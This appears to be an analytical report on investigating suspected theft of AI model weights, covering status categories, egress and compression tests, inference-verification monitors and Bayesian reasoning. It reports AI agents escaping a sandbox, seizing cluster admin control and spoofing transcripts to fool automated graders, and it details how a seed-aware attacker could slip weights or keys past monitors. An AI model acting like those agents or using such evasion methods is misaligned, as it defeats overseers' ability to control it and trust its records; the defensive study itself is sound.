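| An intruder downloaded encrypted weights, and the key is secure | Confirmed | Unlocated | Shown to be inactive |
| Encrypted weights left in March, and someone stole the key in June | Confirmed | Unlocated | Unknown since June |
| An unencrypted backup drive is lost | Not ruled out | Unlocated | Unknown |
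| A compressed copy of a private model appears on a public download site | Confirmed | Located | Unknown |
| An outside service runs a fine-tuned descendant on unidentified servers | Confirmed | Unlocated | Observed running |
| Someone who received a leaked copy says they have deleted it | Confirmed | Unlocated | Unknown |
| A competitor trained a distilled imitation on the model's answers | No record | None | None |

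If only part of a model is known to have been stolen, say 30% of the weights, the record should name the stolen files and separately state whether the other 70% was taken. The logs may show that it wasn't, or they may end too early to tell. RAND warned that for some models, even a fragment as small as 30% might be dangerous.

The two encrypted cases show that the danger can change after the weights have left. No further weights left in June, so the date of departure is still March, but the holder of the file may now be able to run it. If investigators know only that the key was stolen between May and July, activity should be "unknown" from May. "Shown to be inactive" requires evidence that the key is safe, such as a record of everyone who used it. If the owner merely assumes that the key is safe, activity should be "unknown" from the start.

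Investigators have to match the compressed copy and the fine-tuned descendant by fingerprint. The descendant counts as a copy because most of its content comes from the stolen weights. A weak match would justify only the status "suspected". Investigators also have to rule out the simpler possibility that the outside service is forwarding its customers' questions to the owner's servers through an ordinary account or a stolen key. Its answers would then carry the right fingerprint even though no weights had left those servers.

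A holder's statement that they deleted a copy is evidence, but an investigator must examine the storage before the copy can be classified as "verified destroyed." Even then, the entry for possible duplicates stays open.

Distillation gets no record here because it doesn't copy weights. If tests later suggest that the competitor's model contains the owner's weights, that is a sign of a transfer and a reason to open a record.

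### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

An April 2026 incident at Anthropic is a useful test because many people described it as a breach of the model. The company had given a limited group of firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too useful to hackers for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day the company announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

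Anthropic told Agence France-Presse that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, 2026). The company had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

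The group got in by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the guess drew on Anthropic's naming habits, which the group knew from an earlier data breach at the AI recruitment company Mercor. One member also had privileged access through work for an Anthropic contractor. The same article raises the possibility that the incident exposed other Anthropic models.

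These accounts describe people sending requests to a model on a server. The live demonstration was good evidence that outsiders could use Mythos, but someone without any of the weight files could have given it. News reports can easily blur the difference between using a model and having its weights. In the Agence France-Presse story, the users "got hold of Mythos", a phrase that could equally describe theft of the weights.

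An outside assessor should have recorded departure as "not ruled out", with low confidence, based on the evidence public in April. "Suspected" would have required a sign of a transfer, and "confirmed" proof that the weights had reached somewhere they should not be. "Ruled out" was not justified either, because Anthropic's statement that it had detected nothing further does not show that the vendor environment had no route to the stored weights. Anthropic could see its own logs and network settings, so it may have been able to rule out departure even though outsiders could not.

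The whereabouts and activity fields should have stayed blank. The demonstration did not justify entering "observed running" in the activity field, which is for missing and unauthorised copies. According to these accounts, the copy that answered was an authorised one on a server meant to hold it.

The size of a theft shows what could have fitted into it, but investigators need other evidence to establish what was taken. Tom's Hardware reports that about 4 terabytes of data were stolen in the Mercor breach, which is more than the whole Kimi K3 download, but the stolen data included job candidates' profiles and personal information.

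Under the Air Force guidance, unauthorised access to a key normally counts as a compromise. This makes sense for keys because anyone who reads one can write it down. A modern key may be only 256 bits long, while the Kimi K3 download is nearly 50 billion times that size. Someone who can query a model, as with the leaked xAI key, receives answers but not the weights. Access to a model is therefore a reason to check what else the intruder could reach, but it does not confirm that the weights were taken.

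### The risk of convenient labels

More categories can create a false impression of precision. The three fields have ten values in total, which allow 28 combinations even with "verified destroyed" limited to inactive copies. Investigators will often have to choose among these from a few incomplete logs. A company that would rather not report a theft could also misuse the categories, leaving a case at "not ruled out" for years and explaining away each sign that should have moved it to "suspected". The Air Force guidance says that evaluation is "often a subjective process", even when the authority has all the facts.

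A single label would not remove that subjectivity, because somebody would still have to weigh the same incomplete logs. Readers would also learn less about what the logs contained. A company that reports "no evidence of theft" may have complete logs that show no transfer, or it may have kept no logs at all. In the three-field record, only the company with complete logs could enter "ruled out". Separate fields also make some evasions harder. A company that recovers one drive can't use that to suggest the theft never happened, because the record still lists departure as "confirmed".

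Definitions alone will not stop a company from choosing a convenient label. It helps that only "unlocated" and "unknown" can be assigned without evidence, so a company gains nothing by failing to investigate. An independent approver and a right to challenge decisions also help. The Air Force instruction let a command appeal when headquarters upgraded an incident to an insecurity. With weights, the temptation to understate a case is stronger than the temptation to overstate it, so staff should also be able to appeal a status they think is too mild.

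Nobody has tested how consistently people would apply this scheme. An organisation could do so by having two reviewers classify the same past incidents and comparing their answers. The reviewers would most likely disagree over what counts as a specific sign of a transfer. If they often disagree over whether a case is "not ruled out" or "suspected", the organisation should add more examples of each, or merge the two categories and use the evidence field to show the difference.

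## Establishing whether the weights left

To find out whether an intruder who could read the weights also took a copy, investigators have to check the records for each route by which a copy could have left. These records may contain signs of a transfer. They may also be complete enough to rule one out, but this is harder because every kind of record has gaps.

### What the records can show

Egress logs record how much data left a network, when, and where it went. They are the most useful single source for a file as large as a set of weights, but they cover only transfers over the network.

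| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File access | Which account read a checkpoint, and when | Copying from a running server's memory or from the raw disk; a thief using an employee's account |
| Key use | Which account asked to decrypt the weights | Use of a key that someone has already copied; files left decrypted by earlier work |
| Egress volume | How much data left, when and to which address | The content of encrypted traffic; transfers inside a cloud provider's network; drives |
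| Physical media | Which drives people connected, moved or returned | Drives connected to unmonitored machines; copying while a drive was in transit |
| Cloud snapshots | Who created, shared or restored an image of a disk | Images made by a partner or before logging began |

An inference server reads the checkpoint whenever it starts, so a file access log contains many legitimate reads. Investigators can look for reads by an unexpected account or reads that happened when no server was starting. Sometimes there is no log, because cloud services commonly record administrative actions by default but record reads of individual files only if the customer has turned this on.

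Logs of decryption key use matter when the weights are encrypted. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who has copied an encrypted backup from a backup service only has to get a small key out of the main systems. Measuring traffic would not reveal the loss of a 256-bit key. Once an encrypted copy has left, investigators should monitor the key's use for as long as the key exists.

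A snapshot is a stored image of a whole disk. Someone with the right permissions can share it with another customer of the same cloud provider, who can copy it without any data crossing the owner's network. The copying therefore doesn't appear in the owner's egress log. The evidence is in the provider's record of who shared the snapshot, and with which account.

Ordinary working practices also create gaps. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sends large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, so investigators would need the drives' custody records. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuning job that writes weights to a folder everyone on a shared cluster can read. The access log for the original checkpoint then covers only one of the places a thief could find the model.

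### The volume test

Investigators can rule out some thefts by comparing the size of the weights with the amount of data that left the network. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB (a trillion parameters at one byte each) and the smallest usable copy is a sixteenth of that, or 62.5 GB. Investigators add up all outbound traffic during the period at risk and subtract what they can explain. If 40 GB remains, a complete copy did not leave by that route, because even the smallest usable one is larger than that. This assumes that the intruder could not alter the traffic logs.

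The logs also have to cover the intruder's whole period of access. If that was 45 days and the logs go back only 30, removal of the weights in the first 15 days is "not ruled out", however little traffic the later logs record. Drives, snapshots and transfers inside the cloud provider's network need separate tests.

The same 40 GB could hold part of the model or all of a smaller one. It is 64% of the compressed copy, well above the 25% that RAND thought might be dangerous for some models, and a 100-billion-parameter model would take up only 6.25 GB at the same compression. Investigators therefore have to repeat the calculation for every checkpoint the intruder could reach. The test is nearly useless for the add-on files that fine-tuning can produce. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) gives their usual size as 10 to 200 megabytes, which would be too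 small to notice in a few hours of a small team's ordinary traffic.

The total must include every machine that held the weights or could reach them. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. For the 62.5 GB copy, that would be 6.25 MB per server, too little to trigger most alarms that monitor machines individually.

Deciding which traffic counts as explained is the hardest part, because a model's weights could be hidden in the answers sent to customers. Rinberg estimates in a post that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A commenter puts both the daily output of one data centre and the size of a model at 1 to 10 TB. On either estimate, a day's answers could conceal an entire model. Investigators who subtract all customer traffic without checking its content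 are assuming that nobody hid anything in it.

### Limits on outbound traffic

The volume test can work even without logs if outbound traffic is capped. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, hardware enforces the cap. A connection capped at one megabit per second can carry at most 10.8 GB a day, so an intruder with three days of access could have sent out no more than 32.4 GB through it, too little for the 62.5 GB copy. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the same boundary.

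Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this general kind. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, the company's systems can block the traffic. Anthropic says that setting up the controls required it to learn how data flows out of its internal systems. Investigators need the same knowledge to explain traffic after an incident. Rinberg's post suggests compressing a model's answers before they leave, so that the limits can be set even lower. In his team's experiments, a language model adapted to the subject losslessly compressed chatbot text to about a tenth of its size.

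A record made outside the servers would be harder for an intruder on those servers to falsify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. The proposal is meant to verify international agreements on AI, but a company could use such a record after a suspected theft. The company would also have to keep the data, since nobody can reconstruct the traffic from its hashes.

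### How small a usable copy can be

The volume test depends on the minimum size that investigators assume, and compression has lowered it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports shrinking models about 16-fold with little loss. That ratio is relative to 16-bit weights, whereas the sixteenth in the example is relative to 8-bit weights. The measured result was 1.15 bits per parameter, or 144 GB for a trillion parameters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered from a copy compressed to that level answered 54.9% of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

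A 62.5 GB copy of a trillion-parameter model would have only half a bit per parameter. The closest test used 0.58 bits, and the recovered model's score fell to 48.4%, so 62.5 GB is a fairly cautious minimum. That may change, because the same paper suggests that larger models compress better and that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model might survive at 0.1 bits per parameter, although nobody fully evaluated the result. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would need only 12.5 GB, and 40 GB of unexplained traffic would no longer rule out a theft.

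The case record should state the minimum size assumed for the compressed weights, so that reviewers can repeat the test with a lower one. A compression method published after the suspected theft may already have been in private use when the data was sent, although one invented afterward could not have helped the thief.

Compression also makes the theft faster. Under the paper's assumptions about a service that produces text and images, an attacker hiding a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in the output would need about 118 days to extract it without compression and less than four days with 32-fold compression. Investigators therefore cannot rule out theft just because an intrusion lasted a week.

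### Replaying the model's answers

Steganography is hiding data inside ordinary-looking content. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide weights in the model's answers by influencing which of several plausible words is used at each point. The traffic would be normal in volume and go to ordinary customer accounts, so investigators have to examine the answers themselves.

Rinberg and colleagues' method for this, inference verification, relies on the fact that a model's random choices are repeatable. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should give the same answer. The company therefore logs the prompt, answer and seed for each request, and a separate trusted server replays a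 random sample. Tokens that differ from the replay may carry hidden data.

Honest runs also differ slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends on the order of addition, and that order can change with the number of requests a chip is processing. The effect is tiny, but it can reverse the choice between two tokens that are almost tied. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, at about 95% of the points in the answers, every run that reached that point continued with the same token. With a Llama model on their own, more tightly controlled system, the figure was 99.8%.

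Because the verifier has to tolerate these differences, an attacker can hide data in the choice of tokens. If the verifier would accept either of two tokens, the choice between them can carry one bit. Trying to hide data where it would accept only one token risks detection. Adding up how much data each token could hide gives an upper limit on what could have leaked without being flagged.

The researchers measured the limit on four openly published models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, an undetected attacker could send less than 0.5% of what the tokens could theoretically carry, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. The check wrongly flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens, according to a summary in the online discussion *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*. The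 researchers estimate that stealing a 1 TB model with 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the model to 62.5 GB would cut that to about 12 days on the same assumptions.

Investigators can use the limit to calculate the most data that could have been hidden in a server's answers. A token can carry roughly 16 bits in theory, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. Suppose a server sent a trillion tokens while an intruder controlled it, and a replay of all of them finds no more mismatches than usual. The answers could have hidden at most about 10 GB, so a complete 62.5 GB copy did not leave in them. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports that attackers who also control the prompts can cut the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times on six models, which would raise the 10 GB maximum to as much as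 33 GB.

Billing records offer another check, because hidden data has to reach an account that the attacker can read. At 0.08 bits per token, 62.5 GB would take more than six trillion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $156 million at $25 per million, a price used in the same online discussion. An attacker who can also interfere with billing would not have to pay this.

Replaying an answer takes less compute than generating it because the trusted server can process the finished text in a single pass. Rinberg and colleagues expect replaying to be three to five times as efficient when the text is short. The server can also replay only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If each contains only weak evidence, 100 of them may be necessary, and the sample has to be 12,460 to have the same chance of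 including that many.

The guarantee depends on conditions that an intruder might undermine: the trusted server must be free of tampering, the logs must include every answer that left, and the attacker must be unable to influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will replay. The limit does not cover other channels on the same machine, such as deliberate variation in the timing of replies. After an incident, investigators can use the method only if the company was already logging answers and seeds. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a version of the software saved before the intruder arrived as the trusted copy.

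### Combining evidence from many answers

If a company replays answers continuously and tests them daily, a test that gives a false alarm on 1% of honest days will give one about every hundred days. Relaxing the test to avoid this lets a patient attacker keep each answer just below the alarm level. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses both problems with a running score.

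The score starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contained a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, and q is a high estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ, which the monitor sets from earlier answers, determines how far a single answer can move the score. Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.6, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. If one honest answer in five is suspicious, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so honest traffic does not raise the expected score.

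A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. To keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 1% over the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts, the company sets the alarm at 100. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, because a higher chance would make the games worth more than the $1 stake. If an attack raised the share of suspicious answers in the example from 20% to 50%, the score would typically pass 100 after about 21 answers.

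A mismatch alone is not suspicious, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers in the four models tested contained at least one. The monitor therefore measures how close the two leading tokens were, since rounding can easily reverse a close choice but seldom a clear one. It averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for the gap. The experiments set the alarm at 200, which corresponds to an α of 0.5%, and allowed another 0.5% for the chance that the estimates of q were too low.

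The researchers simulated two kinds of attacker. The first did not know the seed, so could not tell which choices would look innocent. The second knew the seed and changed only tokens that were nearly tied, at three rates of leakage. The table shows how often the alarm went off within 250 answers, over 1,000 sequences drawn from the same pool of test answers.

| Model | Seed unknown | Seed known, slow leak | Seed known, medium leak | Seed known, fast leak |
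|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The alarm never went off on honest traffic. When the attacker did not know the seed, it typically went off after 6 to 14 answers. The last two models were much harder to protect against an attacker who knew the seed, because their honest runs differed from the replay three to four times as often, which made the attacker's changes harder to distinguish from normal variation.

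For comparison, the researchers applied the token classification of Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This rule flagged at least 98% of honest sequences and missed every attack made without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results from many tokens, so the comparison tested one possible rule.

The fastest undetected leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token, or 3.8 GB over a trillion tokens. That is too little for a complete copy of the trillion-parameter model, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens. If a thief already has an encrypted backup of the model, a leak too slow to detect could supply the key and give them a working copy.

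The false-alarm guarantee also depends on calibration. The company has to estimate q from answers that the same model gave to similar prompts, on the same hardware and software, while the server was known to be clean. A new type of customer or a software update can make honest traffic look suspicious. If the intruder was already leaking data during calibration, the monitor may treat the leak as normal. This is a serious problem when nobody knows when an intrusion began.

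### Which findings justify each status

Investigators assess each route separately, and the least reassuring result determines the departure status. If four routes have complete, clean records and a fifth has no records, the fifth determines the status.

**Ruled out** is easiest to justify by showing that the intruder could never read the weights or obtain a key to them. Otherwise, the finding depends on logs and egress volume. In a typical case, an intruder might have had access to one storage server for nine days. Complete logs show that nobody read the checkpoint unexpectedly, created a snapshot or connected a drive, and the server's total egress was 3 GB. If that volume rules out only a complete copy, investigators should record that and leave fragments at "not ruled out".

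**Not ruled out** is the usual status when the logs start too late or the company did not keep the seeds it needs to replay answers. It also applies when unexplained egress above the minimum size consists of small transfers to many addresses with no link to the intruder. A clean search of incomplete logs may make theft less likely, how much depending on the quality of the search, but it does not change the status.

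**Suspected** applies when, for example, an unexpected account reads the checkpoint and 70 GB goes to an unfamiliar address within hours. Sharing a snapshot with an unknown account is also enough, even if nobody can tell whether the recipient copied it. An alarm from replayed answers justifies this status once investigators have ruled out a software fault, an update and a change in the prompts.

A finding of **Confirmed** requires evidence of what left as well as how much. An encrypted transfer that exactly matches the checkpoint's size supports only a strong suspicion. Proof could be a cloud provider's record that an outside account copied a disk image containing the checkpoint, captured traffic that investigators can decrypt and match to the checkpoint's hash, or the file itself, found outside the company. If the file is found, a forensic watermark (a hidden mark in the weights) might show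 which data centre it came from. Finding the file outside the company also overrides any earlier finding that ruled out departure. The company then has to work out which test failed and reopen other cases that relied on it.

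## What may be concluded when nothing is found

A search for stolen weights may find no suspicious transfer, buyer or copy. The more likely the search was to detect a theft, the stronger the evidence that none occurred. Complete logs with no sign of a transfer are good evidence that no copy left the company, but a year without news is almost no evidence if the company was not monitoring anything.

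### Updating on a clean search

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a copy left. Let d be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the search would have revealed a departure if there had been one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a copy left is

p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

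The numerator is the chance that a copy left and the search missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no copy left. The formula assumes that investigators resolve every false alarm, so a search always finds nothing when no copy has left.

Suppose investigators start with a 5% probability that a copy of the weights left, and their monitoring catches 80% of departures. In 1,000 cases like this one, a copy leaves in 50, and the monitoring catches 40 and misses 10. The logs are also clean in the 950 cases where no copy left, so a copy left in 10 of the 960 cases with clean logs, or about 1.0%. If doubts about the logs cut the detection probability to 30%, the monitoring misses 35 of the 50, and the probability that a copy left given the same clean logs is 35 in 985, or about 3.6%.

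The chance of detecting a theft can easily fall from 80% to 30% if investigators think there is only a 37.5% chance that the logs are complete and genuine, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.30. They have to estimate the chance that the logs are sound on the assumption that a theft took place. An intruder skilled enough to take the weights is more likely than most to have edited the logs, so an estimate based on ordinary intrusions will be too high.

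A second search helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. If two independent searches would each catch 80% of thefts and both find nothing, a 5% probability of theft falls to about 0.2%. Reading the same logs twice lowers it much less. If there is a 10% chance that a thief would have erased every trace from the logs, rereading them can't lower the probability below about 0.5%.

The starting probability is usually the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has a reliable count of weight thefts to base it on. Investigators can deal with this by giving results for several starting points:

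| Probability before the search | After, if d is 30% | After, if d is 80% | After, if d is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 4.8% | 0.25% |

None of these results changes the departure status by itself. "Ruled out" requires proof that covers every route, so a 1.0% chance is not enough. The figures belong in the evidence field with the values of p and d used to calculate them, so that a later reviewer who distrusts the logs can redo the calculation.

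### Silence after a confirmed theft

Suppose investigators have confirmed that a copy of the weights was stolen but don't know what became of it. They estimate a 30% chance that somebody is using the copy publicly, for example by selling access to it, a 60% chance that somebody is holding it privately, and a 10% chance that the thief has destroyed it. Each month, their monitoring has a 5% chance of finding a copy in public use and no chance of finding one in private hands.

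If the copy is in public use, the chance of twelve silent months is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54%. If it is in private hands or destroyed, silence is certain. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of silence, and rescaling so that the three add up to 100%, gives these results:

| Months of silence | In public use | Held privately | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
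| 12 | 18.8% | 69.6% | 11.6% |
| 36 | 6.3% | 80.3% | 13.4% |
| 60 | 1.9% | 84.1% | 14.0% |

As monitoring continues to find nothing, public use becomes less likely, and most of the probability it loses shifts to a careful private holder. A private holder was six times as likely as destruction at the start, and that ratio is unchanged after five years because the monitoring could not have distinguished between the two. Even if nothing were ever found, the probability of destruction would not rise above one in seven. An owner therefore cannot conclude from a quiet year that the copy is gone.

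To tell those two possibilities apart, investigators need evidence that only one of them would produce, such as a seized machine or an informant's account. Until they have it, the copy's whereabouts remain "unlocated" and its activity "unknown". The fall in the first column doesn't justify "shown to be inactive", because whoever holds the copy can run the model without offering it to anyone.

The monthly 5% also needs evidence to support it. If the monitoring covers only a few download sites and the true figure is 1%, the chance of public use is still about 28% after a year. The example also assumes the holder's intentions won't change, but a private holder may decide to sell in the second year. This is a reason to continue some monitoring even when current public use seems unlikely.

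### Krueger's demand for proof

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger publicly asked whether the model's weights had been copied out too. In *…but have the weights left the server?* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI had not noticed the escape for days. Outsiders could not rule out that a copy of the model was running on somebody else's computer. He thought the question was an obvious one because models had tried to exfiltrate their weights in earlier experiments.

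After every escape from a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which an agent runs, Krueger wanted developers to demonstrate that no copy of the model's weights had left. He thought the demand was justified however unlikely a theft seemed. He admitted that a theft did not seem very likely to him, and that he had held back at first for fear of sounding alarmist. He worried about the precedent, because as far as he knew nobody had made the demand and people were treating the incident as over.

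Krueger compared AI with other safety-critical industries, which demand failure rates like one in a million and a detailed safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe). He thinks AI companies cannot do this in general and so should not be building these systems. His narrower request after an escape was for as much evidence as the company could provide, enough to convince independent experts that no rogue copy was at large.

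Some readers disagreed. One replied that OpenAI had disclosed nothing to suggest a breach of its weights, so the probability of one was still what it had been before the incident. The reader argued that an agent moving through the company's own network towards the weights would set off far more alarms than one escaping from a sandbox, and did not rely on OpenAI to admit a breach.

Others pointed out that the weights are almost certainly stored on separate, better guarded servers, so an agent that escapes from its sandbox is still far from gaining access to them.

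Krueger agreed that a theft was unlikely but said this missed his point, which was that OpenAI had a responsibility to build and present the case to a very high level of confidence. He also asked whether the logs could support such a conclusion, whether anything could have tampered with them, and how far anyone could trust an investigation that relied heavily on AI.

The readers were arguing about p and Krueger was asking for d, and both affect how hard the proof would be. To get from a p of 5% to one in a million, a search would need a detection probability, d, of about 99.998%, which no real investigation could show. If separate servers justify starting at one in 10,000, a d of 99% is enough to reach the same target. The readers' argument could therefore make the proof Krueger wanted much easier, provided that somebody shows the separation held.

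According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July and read 956 entries in a service that stores passwords and keys. OpenAI does not state in the report whether any of those entries gave access to storage that held weights, or whether any weights were taken. It reports locking down the weights of the models involved by 23 July, but that would not affect a copy made earlier. On 29 July, staff found another checkpoint from the same family, so the first sweep had been incomplete.

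OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that its review had so far identified no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Without knowing what the review covered, readers cannot judge how likely it was to detect a transfer of weights.

The outside investigation could not settle whether weights were transferred either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the extent of the security compromise and everything after 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms. The investigation was unlikely to find a transfer of weights because it did not look for one, so the lack of such a finding barely changes the probability that one occurred.

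An outside assessor should record this case as "not ruled out", with low confidence. Krueger is right to put the burden of proof on the developer, because only the developer has the logs. But no developer can be certain, and a demand for certainty is easy to dismiss as unreasonable. A company can reasonably state which routes it checked, how likely each check was to reveal a transfer, and how it estimated that likelihood. One reader of Krueger's post wanted legislators to make independent forensic access a condition of operating at this scale, which would let someone outside the company make the estimate.

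### Whether the records are genuine

Krueger's question about tampering matters because METR found that agents had spoofed parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined (at least 96 of some 1,300), so that the record showed something other than what the agent had done. All the spoofing METR saw consisted of small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately read. Both findings could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or if the two organisations counted different attempts. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside METR's scope, so the difference remains unexplained.

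The effect of the 7% of transcripts that were spoofed depends on which ones they were. If they were a random sample and completely useless, the detection probability in the first example would drop from 80% to about 74%, and the chance that a copy left would rise only from 1.0% to 1.3%. But agents with something to hide have more reason to tamper. If an agent that took weights had a 62.5% chance of hiding the traces, the detection probability would fall to 30%, and the chance that a copy left would again be 3.6%.

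There is some evidence against the worse possibility. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about tampering always aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. METR also argued that if agents were tampering well enough to erase their traces, it would have expected to find some cases between that and the crude tests it saw.

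That argument depends on how likely METR was to notice those cases. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them, and the automated search that found the 96 missed several others that METR already knew about. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", The Indian Express reports. METR also could not rule out that agents edited older logs after 13 July, when they went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems.

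Investigators should estimate the probability that their search would have detected a theft mainly from records the intruder could not have reached. They can still use other records, but finding nothing in a log the intruder could edit is much weaker evidence that no theft occurred than finding nothing in a log kept out of the intruder's reach.

### How other fields decide without proof

US law on medical records puts the burden where Krueger wants it. Under the rule in eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, any access to or use or disclosure of protected health information that the privacy rules forbid counts as a breach unless the holder demonstrates "a low probability" of compromise. There are narrow exceptions, such as an honest mistake by a member of staff that goes no further. The holder's risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

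- what the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received it
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the holder has since reduced the risk

Under the US health department's *Breach Notification Rule*, a hospital that kept no logs can't avoid notifying people just by saying that it has no evidence of copying. It has to notify them if the information was unsecured and it can't show a low probability that it was compromised.

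The first three factors are easy to apply to weights: which checkpoint was exposed and whether it was encrypted, who had access, and whether they copied it. The fourth is harder to apply, since an owner can rarely verify a promise to delete a copy. The rule also doesn't specify a figure for "low". A developer that adopted it would have to decide in advance whether 1.0% is low enough and whether 3.6% is.

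The presumption determines what the holder has to do. A developer could use it the same way, warning the authorities and changing its keys as if a copy had left, while recording the departure as "not ruled out". Entering "confirmed" because the law presumes a breach would treat a legal default as evidence.

The US military's rules on missing service members cover cases in which nothing may be heard for decades. The U.S. Code's *§ 1507. Recommendation of status of death* allows a board of inquiry to recommend that someone be declared dead only if there is credible evidence that the person is dead, the United States has no credible evidence that the person is alive, and its representatives have searched the whole area where the person was last seen and examined the records of whoever controls that area.

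None of the three conditions involves the passage of time, so a board with no evidence of death cannot make the recommendation even after thirty years. Two sections later, the U.S. Code requires a programme to account for people missing from conflicts as far back as December 1941. A declaration of death can also be corrected. The contents list of U.S. Code's *Missing Persons* (2010) includes a section on people who return alive after being declared missing or dead.

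"Verified destroyed" should have similar protection and require both evidence that the copy was destroyed and no evidence that it survives. The law lets the board go ahead without a search if its representatives tried in good faith to get access and the other side refused. This prevents a hostile government from blocking a decision about a missing person forever. The rule would work badly for weights, because a company or state that refuses access to its servers may be holding the copy. A refusal should therefore not change the status.

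In the third precedent, investigators ended their work without finding two missing spent fuel rods. In November 2000, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report*, staff checking fuel records for Unit 1 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut found that the records did not properly track the rods. Engineers first thought it was a record-keeping problem, the NRC later wrote, but a search of the storage pool did not locate the rods. According to company records, they were last verified there in 1980 (NRC, 2002).

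Nuclear Engineering International reported that the former owner spent $9 million on an investigation. Investigators narrowed the location to four sites: the pool itself, a General Electric facility in California, and waste dumps in South Carolina and Washington State. They concluded that workers had most likely mistaken the rods for instruments of similar size and shape and cut them up in autumn 1979. The pieces probably went to a dump between 1985 and 1992. If the rods were already in pieces by 1980, whoever verified them that year did not notice.

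The regulator's view changed in line with Bayes' theorem. During the search, the NRC considered it highly likely that the rods were either still in the pool or buried at a licensed dump. Afterwards, according to the NRC, its inspectors thought it highly unlikely that the intact rods were still in the pool and agreed that a dump was the most likely place. The search could have found the rods in the pool, so its failure made the pool less likely, but it could not distinguish between the two dumps.

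The inspectors also found no evidence of theft. Much of the case against theft rested on how unlikely it was to begin with, because spent fuel rods are about 13 feet long and dangerously radioactive, and few people could have carried one away. A developer cannot reason this way about model weights, because someone can copy a file without physically removing anything.

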